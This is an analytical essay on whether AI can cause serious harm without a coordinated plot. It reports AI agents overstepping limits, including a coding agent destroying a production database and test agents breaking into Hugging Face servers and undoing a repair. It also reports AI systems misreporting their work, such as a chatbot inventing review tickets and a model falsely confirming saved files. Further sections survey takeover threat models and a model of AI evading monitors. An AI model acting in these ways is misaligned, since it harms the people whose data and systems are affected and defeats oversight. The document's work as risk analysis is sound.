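- A lawsuit alleges that an OpenAI chatbot confirmed the paranoid beliefs of a vulnerable person in a case that ended in a murder and a suicide.

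Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that limited ability could explain the deletions, the token crash and the outage better than a hidden aim could. The AI may have misunderstood its instructions, failed to foresee what its actions would do, or fallen for a manipulative request. This supports the sceptic's view that present AIs are not plotting. It also undermines the conspiracy objection's first premise, that serious harm requires takeover, at least for anyone who considers losing years of work serious.

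Better models should make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the damage also depends on what people let agents control. So far, agents have mostly worked on code and data, where a backup can undo many errors. Shaffer Shane and colleagues warn that the same rate of misbehaviour would do much more harm in power grids, financial systems or the armed forces. If better models make a tenth as many errors but people trust them with systems where each error does 100 times as much damage, the expected damage rises tenfold.

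### How an agent deleted a course database

One of the deletions in their data has an unusually detailed first-hand account by Alexey Grigorev, whose organization DataTalks.Club offers free online courses in data engineering. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, written under the name alexeyondata, he describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted the website that stored two and a half years of his students' work.

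On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was moving a different website to Amazon's cloud. He used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems from a written description and records everything it has created in a state file. Claude advised him to keep the website separate from the course platform, but he put both in the same setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

He had also just changed computers and left the state file on the old one. At about 10 p.m., he let Claude run Terraform, which found no record of the existing systems and began to create everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new systems and stopped the run. He then told Claude to find the duplicates and delete only those.

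While Claude was working, Grigorev gave it the old state file so that it could compare the two sets of systems. Claude replaced the current file with the old one, and Grigorev didn't notice. Terraform's record now described the live course platform. Claude then said it could not finish the job one item at a time and would use Terraform's "destroy" command, which would be "cleaner and simpler". That seemed logical to Grigorev, so he didn't stop it. At about 11 p.m., the command deleted the platform's database, network and servers, along with all the automatic backups he could see.

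He found out when he saw that the website was down. He asked Claude where the database was, and Claude told him it had deleted it. Around midnight, he paid for a better support contract with Amazon, which added about 10 per cent to his bill. Support staff found a copy of the database that he could not see, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows. Without that copy, the work from older courses would have been permanently lost.

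Claude hid nothing from the user. It had advised against the shared setup, said what it was about to do, and answered truthfully afterwards. Each step looked sensible on its own, but the combination of an old state file, a broad command and a person who had stopped checking led to the deletion. Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent and never fully testing his backups. Fortune (2026) also traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, and reports that errors from AI coding tools are starting to accumulate.

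The case also shows how hard it is to classify such incidents from a distance. Shaffer Shane and colleagues include it among their scheming-related incidents, but Grigorev's account contains no sign of scheming, so some of the other 697 may be ordinary mistakes too. *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public record of AI incidents, attributes the incident to overreliance and insufficient safeguards, which fits his account much better. But the entry also reports the data as lost, although Grigorev recovered it a day later. A single run also can't show whether Claude would make this mistake every time or only occasionally. Finding out would require recreating the situation and running it many times, as Hägele and colleagues did with their questions.

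Grigorev now lets agents write plans but runs every destructive command himself. He has also turned on deletion protection, keeps backups that Terraform doesn't control, and has a program restore a copy of the database every night to test the backup. These measures don't depend on knowing Claude's goals. They would also make deliberate sabotage harder, so they are worth adopting whether or not one expects an AI to plot.

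### Damage that nobody notices

When an AI does damage by accident, it doesn't try to hide the result, so the victim usually finds out quickly. A missing database, for example, is hard to overlook. This is the best reason to expect people to learn from such accidents, and Grigorev had begun to add safeguards before he got his data back. But some harm goes unnoticed even though no one is hiding it.

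Some false reports from an AI go unnoticed because nothing looks wrong. In one incident that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, the chatbot Grok told a user for months that their proposed edits to Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, were in a queue for human review. It invented ticket numbers and waiting times, but there was no queue that it could use. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 twice confirmed that it had saved some files when it hadn't, and the data was lost. The count of 698 includes only what users noticed, understood and were free to post about. Many companies don't allow such posts, so the true number is almost certainly higher.

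Slow damage can look like progress. In the example with three goods, suppose the AI moves one unit a year. After seven years, only one unit of the third good is left, but people are still better off than when they started and only about 4 per cent below their peak. A loss that small could easily go unnoticed among the other changes in those years. In the eighth year, they lose the last unit and are worse off than at the start. Anyone who judged the AI by its results so far would have approved of it for most of that time.

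Harm can also be spread so thinly that nobody complains. If a fault in an AI assistant wastes one minute a day for each of 10 million people, they lose about 167,000 hours a day in total, which is as much as roughly 20,000 people work in a day. No single user loses enough to report it, so a company would find the fault only if it measured how much time its users spend.

Damage is hardest to detect when it affects things that nobody measures. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a website that recommends articles or videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers leave well-being out of the system's objective. In the model, the website's total value rises, levels off and then falls, whichever two of the four features the designers include.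 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue that real recommendation systems have contributed to clickbait, addiction and polarisation in this way.

A company could look for such damage from its recommendations by giving a random group of users a chronological feed and comparing them with everyone else, much as researchers compare an agent's effects with doing nothing. This would probably show whether the recommendations make individual users unhappier, but it would be much less likely to reveal polarisation, because users with the chronological feed still argue and vote among people who see the recommendations.

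## Harm from many systems that never agreed on anything

An AI that fails alone does limited damage if people can turn to other systems that still work. That protection disappears when many systems fail together, which can happen without any plan. Companies may all build on one model, so their systems share its flaws. They may use different models that learned the same mistakes from similar data, which would help explain why models from three companies made such similar errors in Spiro's forecasting study. Competition may push companies to take the same risks. Their systems may also react to each other, so one system's error becomes the next one's input. In Carlsmith's correlation cases, AIs seek power separately, but systems can fail together even if none of them seeks power.

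Suppose 1,000 banks use AI to decide who gets a loan, and each AI has a 1 per cent chance per year of a misjudgement that ruins its bank. If the AIs fail independently, about ten banks fail each year and the others can take on their customers. If all the banks use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, no bank fails in most years, but about once a century they all do. The average is ten failures a year in both cases. The shared model has an 82 per cent chance of causing no failures in its first 20 years (0.99^20), so it would probably look much safer than the separate ones.

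### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Staff of US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The trading programs involved were far simpler than current AI, but their interactions are unusually well documented.

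The market was already weak that day because of fears about Greek government debt. Much of the crash took place in the E-Mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. By 2:30 p.m., the value of waiting offers to buy E-Minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund group starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
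| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within moments, sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have built up, and the price falls by about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the exchange pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
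| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their normal prices |

The fund's program was set to try to sell, each minute, 9 per cent of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then passed contracts back and forth until volume reached 30,000, it would try to sell 2,700, although nobody new wanted to buy. The fund sold its contracts in 20 minutes. It had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many, using a mix of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time.

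The sale can't be the whole explanation, because the program was still selling while prices rose after the pause. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-Mini trade that day and on the three days before, and found that high-frequency traders followed their usual pattern as prices fell. Together with the slower traders who also bought for quick resale, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. Each program did roughly what its owner had designed it to do, and the crash came from the combination. The official account drew on an early version of this study, so the two aren't fully independent.

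A second crisis then hit individual shares. Many firms had set their trading systems to pause after large price moves so that staff could check what was happening. Some staff feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about, and many firms withdrew from the market. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny. Each firm's pause was sensible, but together the pauses removed the buyers that everyone needed. The exchange's pause worked much better because it stopped all E-Mini trading at once and gave buyers time to return.

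At least one person was also cheating. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader, with manipulating the E-Mini market, including on the day of the crash. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders. People still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash. Even if he contributed a lot, the programs that reacted to his orders were not coordinating with him or with each other.

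*Gradual AI Disempowerment* (Eisenpress, 2024), a short essay for the Future of Life Institute, uses the 2010 flash crash as a warning and says algorithms wiped a trillion dollars off the market. But the market recovered most of that loss within half an hour. Traders still had a good idea of what the shares were worth, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. The crash is strong evidence that systems can fail together without a plot, but it gives little reason to think such failures are hard to recover from.

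### Christiano's two stories

Recovery would be harder if people no longer knew what was going wrong, or if they depended on the systems that had failed. Paul Christiano describes both situations in *What failure looks like* (2019) and considers them more realistic than the usual picture of one malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise.

Christiano's first story is a slow loss of control. Machine learning is best at goals that people can measure quickly. An AI can try thousands of messages to find out which ones win votes for a candidate, but it can't use trial and error to find out whether the candidate would make society better. He expects institutions to use AI to pursue whatever they can measure. Police forces would reduce complaints and make people feel safer, at first by preventing crime but eventually by hiding their failures and intimidating people who complain. Companies would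 raise profits, eventually by manipulating customers and regulators.

These measures would create the problem of an incomplete goal across a whole society. People would correct the measures for a while, until the corrections became too complicated for them. They would then hand that job to AI as well, with another measurable goal. Everyone might never agree at any one time that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for some time.

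None of the AIs in this story needs to want power or have a secret aim. They would deceive people whenever doing so helped them reach targets that people had openly set. Investigators who exposed one deception would find no plot behind it, and the incentive to deceive would remain.

In the second story, the breakdown is sudden and the AIs have worse motives. Some AIs come to seek influence for its own sake. Training might not remove them, because an AI that wants influence has good reason to do well in training. At first they gain influence by being useful and looking harmless. They stop cooperating once people depend so heavily on automation that society could not recover from many systems failing together. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack could start the breakdown. A few systems fail, the disruption puts others in situations they weren't trained for, and more fail or turn against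 people.

In this story, each influence-seeking AI has to hide its own aim, but as in Carlsmith's correlation cases, the AIs don't need to share a secret. So the arguments about slips apply to each AI separately, but those about accomplices who refuse or inform on the others mostly don't.

A breakdown could come with little warning. Suppose each system that fails causes, on average, m others to fail. If m is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average of 1 / (1 − m) failures in total, which is 2 if m is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. If m is above 1, a failure can keep spreading until few systems are left to fail. People could therefore make their systems more dependent on each other for years and see only small accidents, then push m above 1 with one more modest step. Christiano similarly warns that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never get a medium-sized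 failure to warn them.

The danger of such a breakdown depends on how much AI controls when it happens. In a 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that people would probably have been fine if every system trained with deep learning had turned on them at that time. He worried about a later world in which AI runs factories, data centres and investment firms, would fight any war, and does most of the monitoring of other AI. He expects AI systems to become collectively able to take over, even if they never try to.

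### When institutions stop needing people

Christiano's stories both involve AIs that pursue the wrong thing. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if each AI did what its developers intended. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Economies and governments serve people partly because they can't function without them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
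2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for more and more of this human work, and organisations that refuse to use it lose to those that do.
3. As institutions need people less, people lose bargaining power. They can still vote and protest, but it costs a government less to ignore them.
4. Losses in one area make it harder to repair losses in another. Whoever controls the AI economy can buy political influence, for example, and AI can shape the culture in which voters form their opinions.
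5. Eventually, people have too little influence left to reverse the process.

To see how the third step works, suppose a government collects 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on human work. If half of all workers strike, it loses 40 per cent of its revenue for as long as the strike lasts and has to negotiate. If taxes on human work provide only 5 per cent of its revenue, the same strike costs it 2.5 per cent, so workers lose most of their leverage even though they still have the right to strike.

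The second step has the most support from ordinary experience. Eisenpress makes the same point, arguing that companies will have to adopt AI managers and political parties will need AI to win elections. The third step is more doubtful, because institutions also serve people whose labour they don't need. Rich countries support pensioners and disabled people who will never work again. Governments funded by oil are often less accountable to their citizens, which supports the argument, but Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. So the outcome may depend largely on whether people secure their rights and a share of the wealth while they still have bargaining power.

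This argument doesn't require any AI to hide anything. It also stretches the idea of misaligned AI, since every system might be faithfully serving its owner, and a sceptic could fairly call it a political problem that AI makes worse. But people can still lose control in a way they can't reverse.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes such paths more generally in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A decisive risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing power. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms, such as manipulation, security failures and economic disruption, which weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The types differ in how the catastrophe comes about, not in how severe it is. The Flash Crash followed the accumulative pattern on a small scale, because the fund's order hit a market that had already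 lost more than half of its waiting buyers. Christiano's sudden breakdown would look decisive to anyone living through it, but it also depends on years of growing reliance on AI.

The conspiracy objection addresses decisive risks but gives little reassurance about accumulative ones, because the separate harms can be public from the start without anyone knowing their combined effect.

### Whether people could turn back

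Slow changes also give people time to respond. A company that regrets replacing its staff can hire people again, and a government can change a bad target. Regulators began responding to the Flash Crash before they fully understood it. The SEC reported in May 2010 that it was working with the exchanges on a rule to pause trading in any share whose price moved too far. Such a rule also removes the competitive pressure to keep trading, since a firm that stops loses nothing to its rivals if they all have to stop too.

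That solution needs an authority that can bind everyone. Stock exchanges have such an authority, but rival countries don't, and Christiano expects countries that slow down sharply to fall behind economically and militarily. People also need to be able to do the work they take back. During the Flash Crash, some firms switched to manual trading, but volume had risen almost tenfold and their staff could keep up with only some of the shares. People who had handed most of an economy to AI would face a much larger version of this problem, especially if few of them had done the work in years.

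Well-behaved AI could make up for some of the lost human skill. In the discussion under Christiano's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to align other systems better and to undo most of the damage, such as manipulation by social media. He expected people either to recover or to lose nearly all control, and thought a long period in between was unlikely. Christiano had written earlier in the discussion that his median expectation was for people to solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also thought the slow part of his story might last only about a year before a more obvious takeover, because AI progress would be so fast by then. Institutions would then have much less time to adapt than "gradual" suggests.

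Shulman's reply is strong against Christiano's slow story, in which almost nobody wants the outcome. It is weaker against *Gradual Disempowerment*, because an AI that serves its owner well may help the owner keep power that others have lost. People would need AI that serves the public, or laws that require its owners to serve the public.

### A model of the race between AI and oversight

Whether AI can help people keep control depends partly on whether it helps to find and fix misbehaviour faster than it produces it. David Johnston of EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, has built a mathematical model of this race. It divides the AI work that goes into building new AI into two parts. Uncooperative work tends to make later systems harder to oversee and more likely to do the same to their successors, and cooperative work has the opposite effect. The main variables, with Johnston's central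 estimates, are these:

- **Uncooperative share:** 5 per cent of AI work at the start, based on observed misbehaviour of about 2.5 per cent and a guess that developers see half of it.
- **Leakage:** 6.2 per cent of the work done by people and cooperative AI accidentally makes later systems uncooperative.
- **Self-propagation:** uncooperative work reproduces itself as effectively as cooperative work does.
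- **Fixed share:** developers have found and fixed 28 per cent of current misbehaviour.
- **Evasion:** a unit of uncooperative AI work does twice as much to defeat monitoring as a unit of cooperative work does to improve it.

At each step, the new uncooperative work is

(1 − fixed share) × (leakage + self-propagation)

At the start, people do five times as much work as AI. With the central estimates, an uncooperative share of 5 per cent then leads to only about 5.1 per cent of new work being uncooperative. Once AI does nearly all the work, the same 5 per cent leads to about 8 per cent, because human work no longer dilutes the uncooperative work that leads to more of the same. If developers kept fixing 28 per cent of misbehaviour, the uncooperative share would level off at about 16 per cent. But uncooperative systems also get better at evading monitors, so developers end up fixing only about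 19 per cent of misbehaviour, and the uncooperative share settles at about 25 per cent.

Johnston treats anything above 10 per cent as high risk, a line he admits is somewhat arbitrary. On the central path, the share crosses it when AI does about ten times as much of the work as people, roughly 1.4 years after the two are equal. When Johnston drew the uncertain values at random from plausible ranges, 35 per cent of the simulated futures stayed below the line. Any one of these changes would keep the central path below it:

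| What changes | How much it must change |
|---|---|
| Leakage | About half the central estimate |
| Self-propagation of uncooperative work | At least 30 per cent less effective than cooperative work |
| Investment in monitoring | About three times as much |
| Speed of fixing known problems | About six times as fast |

In the model, no AI makes a plan with another, and people don't hand over control on a single day. Uncooperative systems do try to avoid detection, but monitoring also gets harder because there is more AI to watch.

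The 25 per cent figure is much less certain than it looks. Its most doubtful assumption is that all misbehaviour spreads to later systems, which isn't true today. If only a tenth of it did, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5 per cent. Johnston expects misbehaviour to spread more easily in future but has little evidence of how fast this will change. The model also keeps leakage constant and assumes that governments and companies never change their policies, even when they see the problem growing. Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. When Johnston let leakage and self-propagation vary sharply over time, the share of futures that stayed below the line fell from 35 to as little as 20 per cent.

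The model has some data behind it. Anthropic's published test results suggest that known kinds of misbehaviour become half as common about every four months, which is encouraging. The results also fit one of the model's predictions, that newer tests find more misbehaviour in old AI systems than earlier tests did. This supports the model only mildly, because anyone who expects tests to improve would predict the same.

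In the model, a rise in observed misbehaviour is a useful warning, but a low rate doesn't show that people are keeping control. Observed misbehaviour usually rises with the real amount, since systems need time to develop new ways of hiding it. If developers see no more misbehaviour than today when AI does as much of the work as people, the chance of staying below the line rises from 35 to 60 per cent. If they see more, it falls to 29 per cent. But for every simulated future that went well, Johnston found one that went badly in which the two observed rates never differed by more than two percentage points.

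## How large the harm could be without a plot

Most of the real accidents described so far ended fairly well. Share prices recovered from the Flash Crash within half an hour, and Grigorev got his students' work back after a day. A defender of the conspiracy objection can therefore accept that AI does harm without a plot, but argue that people recover from such harm and that only a plot could do permanent damage. The premise that serious harm requires takeover is much more plausible if "serious" means permanent.

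### Three kinds of permanent loss

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three outcomes that people could not reverse:

- **Extinction:** no living humans remain.
- **Irreversible collapse:** people survive, but permanently lose the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation.
- **Permanent disempowerment:** people survive, perhaps in comfort, but permanently lose any meaningful influence over where civilisation is going.

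The number of deaths doesn't determine whether a loss is permanent. Survivors could rebuild after a disaster that killed billions, while a population could be permanently disempowered and still be healthy and prosperous. Even a collapse that lasts for centuries may be reversible, so anyone who claims it is permanent has to explain why the survivors could never rebuild.

Sienicki and Sienicki split the total risk into two parts. In simplified notation, it is

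P(C) × (1 − Q) + G

P(C) is the chance that AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Q is the chance that people then avoid all three permanent outcomes, and G is the chance that they suffer one of them without any such catastrophe. The paper gives no estimates. If P(C) were 10 per cent, Q 95 per cent and G 1 per cent, the total chance of a permanent outcome would be 1.5 per cent.

The sceptic is in effect claiming that, without a plot, Q is close to 100 per cent and G is close to zero. Gradual disempowerment is the main reason to doubt the claim about G, because it involves no sudden disaster that would prompt people to recover. The claim about Q is stronger for extinction than for the other two outcomes.

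### Why extinction by accident is unlikely

Michael Vermeer, who wrote RAND's study of ways to stop a rogue AI, also led a project on whether AI could kill everyone, which he describes in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American). His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute it by looking for scenarios involving nuclear war, disease and climate change.

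Firing all of the world's nuclear warheads, of which there are at least 12,000, would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. A combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone, but an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team also found that a few hundred megatons of the most powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to evade international monitoring to produce that much.

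Vermeer concludes that extinction is possible, but that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after society had collapsed. These conditions are good support for the sceptic because they include both a plan and secrecy. But they don't require a conspiracy among AIs, since a single AI could meet all four.

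The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI could take control without killing nearly so many people. The Netherlands, for example, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 of the country's 9 million inhabitants, or about 0.01 per cent. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any means and at any pace.

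The Dutch example leaves out the rest of the fighting, and an army had already invaded the country. The occupation ended after five years because the Netherlands had allies. People who lost control of the whole world would have no allies elsewhere, so the Observatory is right that how hard it is to kill everyone is a poor guide to how hard it is to take over. But an AI would have to be trying to seize control to do so in this way, so the example doesn't show that the harm from an accident could be permanent.

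### From a local failure to a permanent one

Sienicki and Sienicki describe how a local failure could become permanent. It would have to spread widely, continue despite attempts to stop it, grow into a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and then persist despite efforts to recover. These stages can overlap, but each needs its own evidence. Neither of the following cases came close to that scale, but they show how an accident and a deliberate attack can differ at these stages.

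| Stage | Deletion of the course database, February 2026 | Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Claude runs a command that deletes more than its user wanted | Agents use exposed credentials to break in |
| Spread | The command deletes the platform's servers and visible backups, but affects no other organisation | Agents run commands on 41 servers and later attack OpenAI's own network |
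| Intervention | Grigorev sees the command coming and doesn't stop it | OpenAI misreads several warnings, and Hugging Face shuts the agents out on 13 July |
| Recovery | Amazon restores a hidden copy within 24 hours | OpenAI's first repair fails, and it stops the test on 20 July |

The person who could have stopped the deletion didn't, and the loss was nearly permanent, but the damage couldn't spread any further. Once Amazon restored the data, the problem stayed fixed because Claude wasn't trying to delete the data again.

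The agents carried out the July attack deliberately, but only to pass a test. They undid OpenAI's first repair within a week because they were still pursuing that goal, not because they were trying to make recovery impossible.

More time may hardly help people recover from harm caused by an opponent, even when it would make recovery from an accident almost certain. Suppose each attempt at recovery has a 50 per cent chance of success. After an accident, the chance that ten attempts all fail is only 0.1 per cent (0.5^10). But if an opponent uses the time between attempts to halve the chance of success, from 50 per cent to 25, then to 12.5, and so on, the chance that every attempt fails is about 29 per cent, even if people never stop trying.

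An accident could have a similar effect if it destroyed the means of repair. In Sienicki and Sienicki's example, a communications failure hinders the emergency response, which delays the repair of the communications. Spare parts might also run out, or the people who knew how to run a system by hand might die. But people live in many places and depend on different infrastructure, so some would probably keep what they needed to rebuild. Nobody has convincingly described how an AI accident alone would stop people everywhere from rebuilding.

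The sceptic is therefore right that a sudden accident is much less likely than a deliberate attack to cause permanent harm. That is a reason to fear AI opponents, but they wouldn't need to conspire. One rogue system could obstruct recovery, and so could many systems acting separately and openly.

### Steps that multiply and routes that add up

People also disagree about how to combine the probabilities. Sceptics often point out that a disaster requires a chain of events. If it needs six steps and each has a 50 per cent chance, the chance of all six is only 1.6 per cent (0.5^6). This is a conjunctive argument, because every step has to happen. In a disjunctive argument, any one of several routes is enough. If there are five independent routes and each has a 2 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is 9.6 per cent (1 − 0.98^5).

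The two arguments are compatible, since each route has its own steps. If there are five independent routes, each with six steps that have a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one route succeeds is about 7.6 per cent.

Both methods are easy to abuse. A sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into more steps and forgetting that earlier steps make later ones more likely. If the first of the six steps has a 50 per cent chance, but each of the others has a 90 per cent chance once the previous steps have happened, the chance of all six happening is 30 per cent, not 1.6 per cent. Someone who fears AI can make disaster look likely by listing more routes to it. Fifty independent routes at 2 per cent each give a 64 per cent chance of disaster, but many of the fifty may be the same route under different names.

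The researcher Kaj Sotala set out the disjunctive case in a 2018 book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, and summarised it in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*. He thought most discussion had focused on one story, in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Critics could fairly complain that this story had too many specific details. Sotala replied that an AI needn't be superintelligent if it is good enough at one dangerous skill, such as hacking, biological warfare or manipulating people. It also needn't escape, because its owners might release it to make money, or follow its advice so faithfully that it would be in charge anyway.

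An AI also doesn't need a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it take over the world. Sotala defines a major strategic advantage as one "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", where a catastrophe means serious global damage and at least ten million deaths. An AI that killed hundreds of millions of people in a failed takeover would have had only a major advantage. He combines these possibilities into four example scenarios. The last column of the table follows from his descriptions, though he doesn't sort the scenarios by secrecy.

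| Scenario | Advantage | What happens | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classic takeover | Decisive | One AI improves itself, escapes, gathers resources and strikes | The AI's preparations |
| The gradual takeover | Major | People hand more and more work to AIs until they depend on them | Nothing needs to |
| The wars of the desperate AIs | Major | Many AIs attack despite poor odds, because each expects its odds to get worse | At most, each AI's own aim |
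| Is humanity feeling lucky? | Decisive | A company follows its AI adviser until nobody can stop the company | The adviser's sabotage of other AI projects |

None of the four requires a secret that many AIs share, so they directly challenge the premise that takeover requires many systems to act together. The desperate AIs are also a problem for titotal's argument that the hastiest plotter will give people a warning, because in Sotala's version the warning could itself kill millions. He adds that such a catastrophe could weaken institutions and make long-term planning harder. Even if people could have recovered from it, they would then be less able to control the next dangerous AI, which might cause a disaster they couldn't recover from.

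Still, a list of possible routes doesn't show that any of them has even a 2 per cent chance.

### Why shared safeguards spoil the sums

The calculations above assume that steps and routes are independent, which is often wrong because the same safeguards protect against several dangers. Safeguards that always fail together, like the AI guards that shared a flaw, are also no better than a single safeguard.

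Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven techniques for making AI safe through training or design, such as training on human feedback and having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge. They considered seven conditions that might defeat these techniques, such as a company refusing to pay for safety or AI suddenly becoming much more capable. They tentatively concluded that many of the techniques could fail under the same conditions. Their study did not cover monitoring and emergency shutdowns, which may fail for different reasons, though the July incident showed that a company can also neglect several such safeguards at once.

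Shared safeguards can make an estimate too low or too high. Suppose something dangerous starts down each of five routes, and the same three safeguards protect all five. Each safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time, and all three always fail together.

| What somebody assumes | Estimated chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| The safeguards fail independently, and so do the routes | 0.5 per cent |
| The safeguards fail together, but the routes are independent | 41 per cent |
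| The safeguards fail together, on all routes at once (the true case) | 10 per cent |

The first person multiplies the probabilities of three failures that are really one and gets an estimate 20 times too low. The second person knows that each route has a 10 per cent risk but counts the same failure five times and gets an estimate four times too high. Dung and Mai conclude that developers should often prefer a less reliable safeguard that fails for different reasons to a more reliable one that fails along with the rest.

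### Two views from November 2026

Recent estimates of the danger depend more on how fast people expect AI to change the world than on formal calculations. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto in November by saying there was a high risk of AI takeover within three years. He meant a world in which AIs make the important decisions and people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thought the chance was "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible.

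In an interview published a week later, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. The estimates are compatible, since a steady risk of 21 per cent a year compounds to about 50 per cent over three years. But they are one expert's judgement, and he did not derive them from a model like the ones above.

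Christiano had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He now sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless companies slow down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of Christiano's reasons was the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month.

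He also thinks that companies' security is too weak. If they slowed down for safety, somebody could steal their models or methods and race ahead, so slowing down might not work in an emergency. He therefore wants them to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thinks would take months, possibly up to a year.

*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) describes the kind of takeover Christiano has in mind. Rogue agents inside an AI company gain control of it, as in a much larger version of the Hugging Face incident. The agents copy themselves outside the company, billions of copies take over internet-connected systems, and they eventually overthrow the US government.

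This scenario fits the premise that many AIs must act together. Christiano disagrees with the conspiracy objection mainly about time. If AI becomes superintelligent within months, the agents don't have to hide for long, so they have fewer chances to slip. He also doubts the objection's last premise, that companies' risk assessment and governance are good enough to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly. OpenAI's eight weeks of missed warnings are good evidence for that doubt, but much weaker evidence that superintelligence is so close.

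The same month, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argued that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and its performance on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected them. Even if AI discovers drugs faster, people still have to run clinical trials that take years.

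If they are right, the premise that people notice a slip and act in time is more plausible, because people will have more time. But their argument applies best to AI that people choose to adopt. A hospital can wait years before it uses a new drug, but the July agents didn't wait for Hugging Face's permission to use its servers. Slow adoption would still help against an AI like that, because the AI could seize only what computers already controlled.

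Kapoor and colleagues also consider resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They want alignment to be one of a broad set of defences, and they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Resilience bears on the sceptic's claim that people will recover from harm caused without a plot. In the formula above, raising Q from 95 to 99 per cent would cut the risk of permanent loss through catastrophe from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent, even if catastrophes remained just as likely.

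So the sceptic is partly predicting how well people will prepare. Preparation such as Grigorev's nightly backup tests works best against accidents, because an AI trying to stay in control would have a reason to attack the backups too.
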